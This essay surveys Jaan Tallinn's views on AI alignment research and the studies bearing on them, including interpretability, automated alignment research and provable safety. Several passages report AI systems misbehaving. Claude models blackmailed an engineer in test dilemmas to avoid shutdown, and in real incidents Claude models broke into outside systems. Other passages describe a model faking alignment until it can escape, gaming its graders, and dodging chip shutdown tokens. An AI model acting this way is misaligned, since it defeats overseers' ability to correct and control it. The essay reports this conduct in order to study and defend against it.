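# Jaan Tallinn on the progress of AI alignment research and what alignment would require

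## Who Tallinn is and what he expected of alignment research before 2022

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who was a founding engineer of Skype. He has funded artificial intelligence (AI) safety research since about 2009 and invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies that build AI. He thinks safety research is far behind work on making AI more powerful. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if AI escapes human control, and that companies have to stop training new models (Dina, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, 2026).

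Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Capabilities are what a system can do, whether or not it is safe. A company can make a model much better at writing software without learning anything about how to make it follow instructions, and Tallinn worries about the resulting gap between capabilities and alignment. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developers start with pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. They then teach it skills such as coding in later stages. According to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), Tallinn wants a pause, or moratorium, in which developers would stop training more capable models while existing ones stayed in use and people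 prepared the next steps more carefully.

### Career and financial interest

Tallinn first worked on Kazaa, a program for sharing music and other files over the internet, and then used similar technology to help build Skype, as Kahn recounted in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (2020). While still at Skype, in 2007 or 2008, he came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that machines smarter than people could wipe them out. There were about a thousand essays, in no clear order and full of cryptic links, so Tallinn wrote software to sort and annotate them. In 2009 he arranged to meet Yudkowsky. He told Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, in April 2026 that he was convinced after that. Kahn traces Tallinn's concern to his early investment in DeepMind, but Tallinn's own account fits the dates better, because he recalls knowing DeepMind's co-founder Demis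 Hassabis only since about 2011.

He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts in 2014. Both work on existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

Early in 2021 Dario Amodei was looking for investors in a new AI company, Anthropic, and approached Tallinn among others, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn led the first funding round, which raised $124 million, according to the Anthropic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Faisal's *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (2026) reports that Tallinn's stake is now worth about $18 billion, but names no source. That would be roughly 1.4 percent of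 Anthropic, which was worth $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock exchange, 19 November 2026, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). The $18 billion figure is best taken as an order of magnitude. Seven months earlier Hsu had read out a chatbot's guess of $10 billion, and Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected it.

A holding of that size gives people reason to question Tallinn's motives. Some critics, Dina noted, see the industry's own calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead, and others see predictions of catastrophe as product hype. A halt to training would probably hurt a company whose share price depends on growth, though less so if it could keep selling its current models and every competitor had to stop as well. The stake could therefore give Tallinn a reason to support or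 oppose restrictions on AI, but he was already worried about AI some twelve years before he acquired it. He declined a seat on Anthropic's board because he saw a conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute.

### A record made of interviews

Most of what Tallinn has said about alignment was in answer to questions. At the end of the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he explained that he had no public channel to speak of and preferred to hang around in people's kitchens, by which he meant the kitchens of AI companies. His interviewers were mostly sympathetic to his views. He helped found the institute, and Hsu was making a documentary about extinction risk when he spoke with Tallinn in 2026. The transcript of that conversation attributes some lines to the wrong speaker and garbles others, so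 Tallinn's meaning is usually clear but his exact words sometimes are not. The account of his strategy in the early 2010s comes from interviews he gave much later, so hindsight may have shaped it.

Tallinn does not do alignment research himself. He told Manifold that he mostly defers to the forecasters behind the scenario report *AI 2027* on how soon AI might escape human control. His grant-making also relies largely on other people's technical judgments. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the channels for his giving, a panel of recommenders rates the applicants and debates the ratings. The funders read the arguments and rate the recommenders, and software then calculates the grants by simulating how the money would be spent, a thousand dollars at a time. Tallinn is a good source on what people inside the AI companies believed in a given year, because he has been talking to them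 since before most of those companies existed, but he is a weaker source on whether a particular technique works.

### Homework for the builders

Tallinn recalled on Manifold that his strategy at the start was almost entirely to support the few niche groups that existed and to get people, especially academics, to listen to concerns about the subject. Most AI researchers he met then dismissed the idea that their work could be dangerous. He compared AI to a rocket whose builders worked on the engines and thought little about steering, a metaphor the physicist Max Tegmark took up. The groups Tallinn funded were meant to think about the steering. In some ways, he said in 2021, they "do the homework for people who are developing AI capabilities".

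Tallinn took on the job of bringing alignment research to AI developers because he had a reputation in both groups. He sometimes bought a small stake in an AI company so that he could talk to its engineers. He joked that he invested so that he could stand in the kitchen and warn people about AI, and added that he had literally done so.

Tallinn made the larger investments for a different reason. He assumed that companies such as DeepMind would find money with or without him, so he could only change whose money they took. A venture capital fund manages other people's savings and has a legal duty to seek a profit on them, whereas an investor who risks only his own money can forgo the profit if the founders decide that, say, a military contract is a bad idea. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (April 2023), he said he had wanted "to displace money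 that doesn't care", but by then he thought the plan had failed.

For the plan to work, safety researchers had to finish their research before AI developers needed it, and the developers had to use it even when doing so delayed them or reduced their revenue. Tallinn had little evidence that either would happen. He did have evidence that developers would listen. He said that by 2021, young and capable researchers readily agreed that there was an alignment problem.

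He also hoped that research on the ordinary faults of existing AI would later help make smarter-than-human AI safer. In 2018 and 2020 he gave a total of about $750,000 in cryptocurrency to Faculty, a London machine-learning company he had invested in, for work on problems such as bias, privacy and lack of transparency. He told Kahn that methods for explaining a system's decisions were already useful in medicine and might make it "much safer to deploy something that is smarter than us".

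### Which problems had to come first

Tallinn discussed the content of the research in more detail in July 2019, in Palladium's *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*, an interview with the magazine's editor-at-large, Wolf Tivy. He said that very capable AI would probably determine what the future is like, so people should make sure it creates a future they want. He used a broad idea of alignment, asking for AI "aligned with humanity", which is a stricter test than obedience to a maker or user. Tallinn thought that Facebook's system already failed this test, even though it served its owner well. Borrowing a point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he argued that software built to win clicks was changing the viewers as well as the news feed, because radicalised people click more.

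He then sorted the open problems by deadline. People had to solve some before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn and plan across every field as humans do. Among these he included how to keep a system from deviating from its initial course, as well as its general robustness and motivation. Other problems, including much of metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true, might wait until an AI could help. Programmers would give the machine the task of finding out what people want, so they would not have to write human values into it.

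Tivy objected that this handover raises similar difficulties, and asked how much philosophy people would still have to do first. Tallinn referred him to Wei Dai, an independent thinker on the subject. The question matters because the division makes everything depend on the first group, since an AI with faulty motivation cannot be trusted with the second.

Tallinn nonetheless expected progress to come fairly easily. He reasoned that few people had tried to work on alignment because they had no incentive to, so easy gains probably remained. His example was "preference discovery", the subject of a talk he had given a couple of years earlier at a conference at Asilomar in California. Researchers would use AI to find out which incentives society should be designing for, while companies and politicians were using it to serve the incentives they already had. His inference holds for early discoveries,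 which neglect makes easier, but neglect does not show how hard the later ones will be, and aligning an AI more capable than its makers would depend on those too.

Tallinn was hopeful about the AI companies, with reservations. OpenAI and DeepMind, which he thought were in the lead, both had full-time safety staff whom he considered competent, but he was unsure whether the companies would make use of them. He rated OpenAI above DeepMind, which had added safety work later on. He had heard that the culture at Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, was effectively opposed to discussing safety.

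All this depended on having enough time. Tallinn's median date for AGI was in the 2040s, assuming no other disaster came first, and he put the chance of it arriving within ten years at more than one percent. In 2019 he said that long-term reform of institutions could be very valuable if fifty or seventy years remained, but that with only ten it was "pretty much hopeless" to try to get governments up to speed. By April 2026 he was telling Manifold that the time left was probably years, not decades, which is close to the case he had called hopeless.

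### AI adoption as delegation

In the 2021 podcast, Tallinn suggested doing without the word AI. An AI system, he said, is an automated decision process, and adopting one means delegating decisions that people used to make. Organisations do this for the same reason they hire employees, to get more done before their competitors do, and every manager has seen a delegated task go wrong. Unlike employees, the machines are not human, and they grow more competent over time while people stay at about the same level. People send robots into space and into radioactive places because robots do not care about the environment, and Tallinn expected machines that run companies to be just as indifferent to it.

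The rest of the argument is about competition. Companies already leave outsiders to bear some of the harm they cause, but the people involved in every important decision limit how far this goes. Companies that remove those people can act faster than their rivals, just as automated trading already moves too fast for a human to follow. Under enough competitive pressure, some organisations will remove people from their decisions entirely, and those decisions may be both too fast to check and deeply unethical.

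None of this requires a machine with a will of its own, so the account is easier to defend than most stories about superintelligence. When the interviewer, Lucas Perry, raised the example of an oracle, a system that only answers questions, Tallinn replied that it still decides which sources to query and which result to put first. He did think it safer to delegate to systems that do not act as agents. He also favoured systems that do not model human beings, such as one that makes predictions about chemistry, because he traced much of the trouble to AI that models what people think.

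The comparison with employees does not support one of Tallinn's premises, that the new decision makers "by default" will not care about the rest of civilisation at all. He gave little argument for this beyond the fact that evolution did not produce them. A reader who believes that training can reliably instil such care can accept everything he says about competition and still expect a milder outcome. That disagreement is about what alignment research can achieve, on which Tallinn was much less definite. When Perry suggested that "AI alignment" was also a compressed label that needed unpacking, Tallinn agreed and said that he had not thought much about what the longer version would be.

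### Buying time

In 2021, Tallinn was "very happy" with how much the alignment community had grown over the previous five or six years. He praised its size but named no technical result, perhaps partly because he found research hard to value. He told Perry that he was increasingly keen to fund software because he could measure its usefulness, while with research it is much harder to know what would have happened without the grant. Even then, he thought growth was not enough. He wanted society to resist the pull of commercial and military uses, to "buy us more time", and to spend that time on alignment research and better tools, perhaps including narrow AI systems.

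The wish rested on two beliefs. He thought it very plausible that unaligned AI is easier to build than aligned AI, and he described humanity as only just intelligent enough to build a superintelligence. A species working at the limit of its ability will probably build the easier kind, so it needs a margin of error before it starts. People who trained large models, "black boxes" whose workings nobody understood, had also told him that adding computing power was not yet bringing diminishing returns. If it had been, he could have concluded that something fundamental was missing and that there was still time. He feared that engineers with enough computing power might create minds without understanding what they were doing, just as evolution produced human minds without any understanding.

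Tallinn held many of his 2026 views before 2022, and some go back to the Palladium interview. There he described researchers and their AI tools as a single system in which the tools do part of the work of improving AI. That feedback is now his stated reason for stopping. He also joked that humanity's remaining lifetime is better measured in processor cycles than in years, so that every new chip shortens it. He had already identified computing power as what a government could control, because algorithms are hard to police, whereas satellites can observe a large concentration of processors and the energy it draws. He argued that states should prepare to regulate computing power as they regulate nuclear materials, but added that he was not saying they should do so yet.

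By the spring of 2021 he had still not called for a halt, and he expected more from engineers than from governments. He thought it was more productive to talk to the companies' staff, who were often more worried than their bosses, than to stigmatise the companies as environmental campaigners had done with oil. From Tallinn, the Estonian capital, which is roughly midway between Beijing and New York, he tried to make friends on both sides and introduce them to one another. Agreement between institutions seemed "way harder to build", and he hoped that trust among researchers would eventually spread to their institutions.

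## Why he says safety research is far behind capabilities

In 2021 Tallinn was pleased with how the alignment community had grown, but in April 2026 he told Manifold that safety research was "uncomfortably behind" the technical frontier. He gave his reasons across interviews between 2021 and 2026. Some are about how little effort goes into safety, while others would apply even if the effort were far larger.

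### A thousand dollars to one

In April 2026 Tallinn put spending on AI at roughly $1 trillion a year, including data centres and the energy to run them. Hsu suggested that safety research might get $1 billion at most, and Tallinn thought it "pretty certain" that it got less. On those figures, AI spending would be more than 1,000 times safety spending, though Tallinn cited no tally of either. In his May 2024 interview with Manifold he had put capabilities spending at tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars, so by his estimates it had grown severalfold in two years. He said safety efforts had grown too, but not on a comparable scale.

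Much of the trillion dollars pays for buildings, chips and electricity, and some of that equipment serves people who use existing models. A fairer comparison would set the salaries and computing time for capabilities research against the same costs for safety research. If, say, one dollar in ten of the trillion went to capabilities research, the ratio would fall to 100 to 1, which is still very lopsided. The safety figure is equally uncertain because, as Tallinn acknowledged, it depends on what one counts. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing alignment work, but the company could as easily record the cost as product development. The ratio is good evidence of the industry's priorities, but because it measures spending rather than results, it is poor evidence of how much safety research remains to be done.

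### The easier thing to build

In 2021 Tallinn argued that unaligned AI is probably easier to build than aligned AI, an argument that does not depend on budgets. It is partly true by definition, because anyone who builds a capable and aligned system has also built a capable system, so aligned AI cannot be easier to build. But the definition does not show whether the extra work would take weeks or decades, and Tallinn's call for a margin of error makes sense only if that work is substantial.

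Few customers want an assistant that ignores their instructions, so developers have a commercial incentive to fix the failures that customers notice. They have less incentive to look for faults that appear only in rare situations, or only once a system is capable enough to hide them.

### Time measured in computation

In 2021, Tallinn gave the Future of Life Institute the serious argument behind his old joke that humanity should count its remaining time in processor cycles. If developers get a more capable model whenever they add computing power, dangerous AI will arrive after a certain amount of computation rather than a set number of years. Faster chips would shorten the wait, but they don't make safety researchers think faster. Tallinn estimated that humans operate a million to a billion times slower than AI would.

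Tallinn gave neither a threshold nor a growth rate, but invented figures can show the effect. Suppose that dangerous capabilities require a training run 1,000 times as large as today's largest. If the largest run grows fourfold every year, developers reach that size in about five years, because four to the fifth power is 1,024. If it grows tenfold every year, they reach it in three. In general, the number of years is the logarithm of the required increase (here 1,000) divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A wrong guess about the threshold therefore has a limited effect on the timing. If the required increase is actually 10,000, fourfold growth takes only about twenty months longer. Dina reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and a thousand times that would be 10^29.

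In 2019, Tallinn described a feedback loop in which AI tools help improve AI, which would bring the date closer. According to Daily Baltic, he now argues that this loop is making capabilities grow exponentially. As examples, he told Manifold that coding agents help write the software for training the next models and that chip designers use AI to design the processors that AI runs on.

Raw computation gives only a rough estimate of the timing, though, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. The threshold therefore falls while the training runs grow. If such savings came to threefold a year on top of fourfold growth, the thousandfold gap would close in less than three years. But Tallinn conceded in 2021 that diminishing returns might still stall AI, though he thought this unlikely now that AI was profitable. The argument also assumes that only capabilities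 research benefits from computation. If AI systems can do much of the safety research, faster chips would speed up both.

### Grown, then examined

Tallinn said in April 2026 that a current AI system is "not built, it's being grown". Developers choose the data and training method, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Bridge designers can calculate what load a bridge will bear before construction begins, whereas AI developers find out what a model does largely by running evaluations, which Tallinn described as examining a new alien after it has stepped out of the machine.

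In 2024 he was already uneasy about what might happen before that examination. He told Manifold that society has experience regulating the uses of a finished technology, but that nobody could offer guarantees about the months of pretraining. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had helped him configure his firewall, so the training data evidently contained much of the knowledge a system would need to break out of a data centre. He imagined that some passages in the data might lead a model to simulate an agent that tried to break out. He called this pure speculation, and a lack of guarantees is weak evidence that it happens.

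Developers now do some of their testing during training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training, and that the assessment found several faults. It could catch a problem earlier, but only after the behaviour had emerged.

Even a serious failure can stay hidden for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July. In August, staff found the fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January, in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic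 then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further case as serious.

### When safety work helps capabilities

A larger safety budget might not close the gap, because capabilities researchers can use the results too. In 2024 Tallinn called safety and alignment research a "double-edged sword" because someone who understands a model better, for instance through interpretability, can also make it cheaper to run or more capable. He said then that developers immediately used pretty much every safety advance this way. By 2026 he was making the more defensible claim that many of the safety community's techniques had helped capabilities.

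The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano invented it while leading alignment research at OpenAI. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, although the model had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI later used the method for ChatGPT. The smaller model did not know more than GPT-3, so it gained usefulness more than raw ability. But useful models bring in revenue that pays for larger training runs. Developers also use RLHF to teach models to refuse harmful requests, so the technique has served both safety and capabilities.

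A safety advance with such side effects is still a net gain if it shortens the remaining safety work by more than it brings dangerous AI forward. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safety researchers need ten more years and dangerous AI is eight years away, which leaves them two years short. An advance that saves two years of safety work and brings dangerous AI six months closer cuts the shortfall to six months. One that saves six months and brings dangerous AI two years closer widens it to three and a half years. The harm is smaller if capabilities researchers would soon have made the same discovery.

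Nobody knows these numbers in advance. "Sign uncertainties are everywhere", Tallinn said in April 2026, meaning that people can be much surer that a piece of work will have an effect than that the effect will be good. This uncertainty is a reason to choose safety projects carefully, but it does not show that the field as a whole has done more harm than good.

### Low risk from limited models

Capabilities and alignment have no common scale, so nobody can directly measure how far one trails the other. In *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", although researchers have built tests for common failures such as deception. An easier question is what keeps today's models from doing catastrophic harm. Tallinn said in April 2026 that people mainly rely on AI lacking certain cognitive abilities, and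 that this cannot last.

Six months later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, came to a similar view. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims it did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, which they attributed mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

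METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing, and METR said its conclusions did not change before publication. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged it very unlikely that its models had a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. If they did, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

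This kind of risk stays low only while the models remain limited, and they may already be exceeding those limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the danger from AI that does AI research. Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

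### Alignment training that carries over

The best evidence against Tallinn comes from researchers at Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues started from a failure in which Claude 4 models, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the company's safety training hadn't covered such situations, because it consisted almost entirely of chats, while in the dilemmas the model acted on its own and used software tools. Without relevant training, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave, probably in part from science fiction.

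They then compared ways of closing the gap, using tests that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI resisted the temptation lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the example answers also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this material, about 85 million tokens (words or parts of words), it fell to about 1 percent.

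A very different set of examples did as well with only 3 million tokens. In these chats, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice, yet the training also improved the model's conduct when it had to act for itself. It also did better on a broader alignment assessment. These results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate rose to 19 percent.

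In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefits of this training survived later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also greatly reduced this kind of misbehaviour by training models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. The two studies share several researchers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

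These results weaken several of Tallinn's arguments. Three million tokens is tiny for a training dataset, so a large gain in alignment can come from very little data, however much the industry spends on chips. A developer can shape how a model grows without designing its every behaviour. Teaching a model to advise people through ethical dilemmas also has no obvious use in making it better at tasks such as chip design.

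But the study also shows how easily a developer can mistake a good test score for a solved problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the broader methods. The broader methods have not ended misconduct either. Anthropic has used them on every model it has released since Opus 4.5, and the break-in of January 2026 involved an early version of Opus 4.6, though that version may not have had all of its alignment training.

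Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's smaller models and cannot fully explain why the methods work. They do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, or would keep working as models become more capable. They call aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, told Patel in November 2026 that better grading of AI work should help for the next few generations of models. He thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

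## Which research directions he favours and which he doubts

By April 2023 Tallinn thought that AI research had moved steadily away from systems people could follow. The expert systems of the 1980s ran on rules that programmers wrote after interviewing specialists. Later systems learned from examples labelled by people, and language models learn from vast amounts of unlabelled text. He told Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Pausing the AI Revolution?* that developers now "summon" a mind at great expense and then try to tame it, and he doubted that taming would work for long. He has most favoured research that could help people learn something about a system before it becomes powerful.

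### Interpretability

In the same interview he explained why a model's behaviour does not reveal its motives. Training selects models for how they behave, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. He is most scared of a model that recognises it is in training and behaves as its trainers intend until it can escape. It would look like an honest model on every test, so researchers would have to examine its internals to tell the two apart.

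A language model is a network of simple units called neurons, and interpretability researchers try to work out what their activity means. Most neurons respond to many unrelated concepts, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei described how researchers find features, which are combinations of neurons that each match a single concept, and then trace how one feature triggers another. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature triggers "Austin".

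Tallinn was hopeful about transparency research in 2020, when he told Kahn that it might make it safer to deploy something smarter than people, for instance by showing the intentions behind its actions. By 2024 he was less hopeful. When Hsu asked on Manifold whether far too little money went into interpretability, Tallinn agreed "on a first level" but warned that the same understanding helps developers improve their models. Hsu thought that putting the world's best mathematicians on the problem might just make models improve ten times faster. Tallinn replied that he was now leaning towards building constraints into the systems.

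Amodei drew a different conclusion. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, and he bet strongly that researchers would have one within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Its researchers had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, though even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools. But Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates the scan might come years too late. He wanted more research, and he wanted democracies to use part of any lead over China to finish it.

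Since then, two leading teams have turned to nearer-term goals. Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring its progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work and now focuses more on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

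One reason is that developers may be losing their easiest way of monitoring a model, which is to read its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore works on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Inspecting this activity also helps investigate incidents such as Claude's break-ins, where much depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

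These investigations confirm part of what Tallinn hoped for in 2020. A monitor for hidden misconduct should also be less useful to capabilities researchers than a complete map of a model. But the monitor detects faults in an existing model, whereas by 2023 Tallinn was asking for guarantees about the next one.

### AI that helps to align AI

Tallinn, who hoped for narrow AI tools in 2021, told the Future of Life Institute that useful tools were very valuable "as long as there are obvious ways to control them". The interviewer, Lucas Perry, described a more ambitious plan in which people would make themselves smarter, build a safe AGI, use it to copy human minds into computers, and have those copies recheck the AGI. Tallinn thought this might be safer than the default path, but he expected AI built from scratch to arrive before anyone could copy a mind.

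Two years later Labenz brought up OpenAI's plan to have AI systems supervise themselves. Tallinn cited Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, as an example of AI constraining AI. He was more afraid of AI that develops the next generation of AI. Once it does so better than any human researcher, he said, AI will create the most capable systems on the planet without human help and possibly without consulting humans.

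Labenz then noted that a model can learn to exploit the biases and blind spots of the people who grade its answers, and asked whether Tallinn saw a promising way around this. "The answer is no", Tallinn said, though he called it an open research question. He said that in theory people would want to "hitch a ride" on AI's growing capabilities to make it more reliable, constrained or predictable. He hesitated to say "more aligned", because he could imagine Yudkowsky calling it silly to point an AI at alignment. Tallinn gave no opinion of his own on automated alignment research, the use of AI systems to do the research that would make later systems safe, either here or in his 2024 and 2026 conversations with Manifold.

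His distinction leaves the question open, because an automated alignment researcher constrains the next model by helping to train it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner give the most encouraging evidence that this can work. They built AI agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a fault to fix, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, and used its safety test scores to improve the method.

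Across ten faults, the agents' best methods significantly reduced the bad behaviour while largely preserving the model's abilities. The methods also worked on a test that the agents had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to attempt the same task, and the researchers' methods did worse. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

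Eight hours is short for a research project, so the comparison does not show that the agents would beat people who had months. Chen and colleagues also chose faults that public tests can score. They left out problems such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors, where the people judging an AI's research could miss its mistakes. In those cases, Tallinn saw no promising way to avoid relying on a fallible judge.

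Geoffrey Irving has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In June 2026 he told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the leading companies all have roughly the same plan, which is to train a model to have a good character, use models to help supervise models, and monitor the result closely. Irving thinks this could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from models still below human level in important respects. He expects a sharp change when models become better than their supervisors.

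His distrust comes partly from his work at DeepMind on Sparrow, a model that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote horribly racist poems. The team could correct Sparrow and try again, but a serious enough failure in a superintelligence might be irreversible.

Irving thinks that having AI systems expose one another's tricks could be an answer to the problem of the fallible judge. He also thinks that theoretical alignment research may be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and verify proofs. A false proof fails however persuasive its author is, and the approach Tallinn singled out in 2024 depends on this.

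### Plans that come with a proof

The approach is provable safety, and Tallinn's example was the work of David Dalrymple, who was then running a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. People first write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and specify which outcomes count as harm. An untrusted AI, sealed in a secure container, then looks for a plan that accomplishes the task. It must also supply a proof that P(harm | plan) < ε, meaning that if the model is correct, the probability of harm under the plan is below a chosen limit, ε. A simple program checks the proof, and people can use the plan only if every step holds.

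The method relies on answers being much easier to check than to find. Dalrymple's example is the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes how fluids flow. It can be very hard to solve, but anyone can calculate how far off a proposed solution is. A neural network can therefore propose a solution without having to be trusted. A more capable AI could find harder proofs while the checker stayed as simple as before. This is one way of hitching the ride that Tallinn described in 2023.

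A plan that passes could still contain something extra, such as a hidden message engraved on a product. Dalrymple would therefore specify each problem so tightly that only one answer is best. For a face mask, people would set the cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps fifty tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape. The AI would have to prove that no other design did as well. He estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly produce 5 to 12 percent of GDP.

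The main objection is that nobody knows how to define "safe" formally for the real world. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), Labenz told Dalrymple that a proof seemed only to move his uncertainty from the AI to the model of the world. For example, a proof that a bridge will stand is of little use if the model leaves out wind.

Dalrymple replied that the model has to rule things out, not predict everything. For example, it could support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent. He expects the underlying assumptions to be fairly short, because the best scientific theories are simple and have held up at scales far beyond power grids or factories. The plans and proofs might be too complicated for anyone to follow, but thousands of scientists could audit the assumptions with AI help.

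This is a good answer for physical systems whose failures engineers can already describe. It is much weaker for harms such as manipulation or a gradual loss of political control, for which no comparable science exists. Dalrymple himself limits the method to uses where people can reliably check how a hazard is defined.

Progress has been mostly theoretical. In 2022 Dalrymple predicted the work would take five to ten years, and in 2026 he said it was on schedule, with useful tools due at the end of 2027. A thesis of several hundred pages on modelling the world was due in September 2026, and programmers had started on Kolm, a database that checks large proofs as many contributors build them. But nobody could yet try the modelling tools, and Dalrymple thought they would come too late to be the main defence against a dangerous superintelligence. He had also assumed that governments would make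 every major developer use such a method, but he no longer thinks so. He now hopes well-behaved AI systems will use the tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against rogue ones.

Dalrymple left ARIA in spring 2026, and the programme continues without him. Tallinn mentioned the departure to Manifold that April but did not say what it meant for provable safety. He called Dalrymple, whose surname is misprinted in the transcript, a strong candidate for the smartest person he knows. Dalrymple still believes the method could work for narrow uses if developers had to pause, so his pessimism is more about politics and timing than about mathematics.

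### Limits in chips and in training

Tallinn borrowed another constraint from synthetic biology. Biologists can make an engineered organism depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, so that it cannot survive outside the laboratory. In 2024 he proposed making AI chips depend on signed tokens in the same way. A secure enclave, a part of each chip that the rest of the chip cannot tamper with, would shut the chip down if the tokens stopped coming.

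He offered this only as a high-level sketch, though he thought engineers could build it. In a working version, an authority would sign each token with a secret key, and the enclave would check the signature with a matching public key. Each token would also have to expire, or someone could record one and reuse it later. Dalrymple also argued for building safety into computer hardware in the Future of Life Institute's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI* (2025).

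With tokens, the chips stop unless someone keeps approving them, whereas an ordinary off-switch works only if someone notices the danger and can reach the switch. Tallinn valued this automatic stop as an invariant, something people can rely on whatever the model is doing. But it would work only on chips that have the enclave, so a model that copied itself to older hardware would escape it. Someone who stole the key could keep the chips running, and the key's rightful owner could use it to shut down a competitor. The tokens would also not stop a model that nobody suspects.

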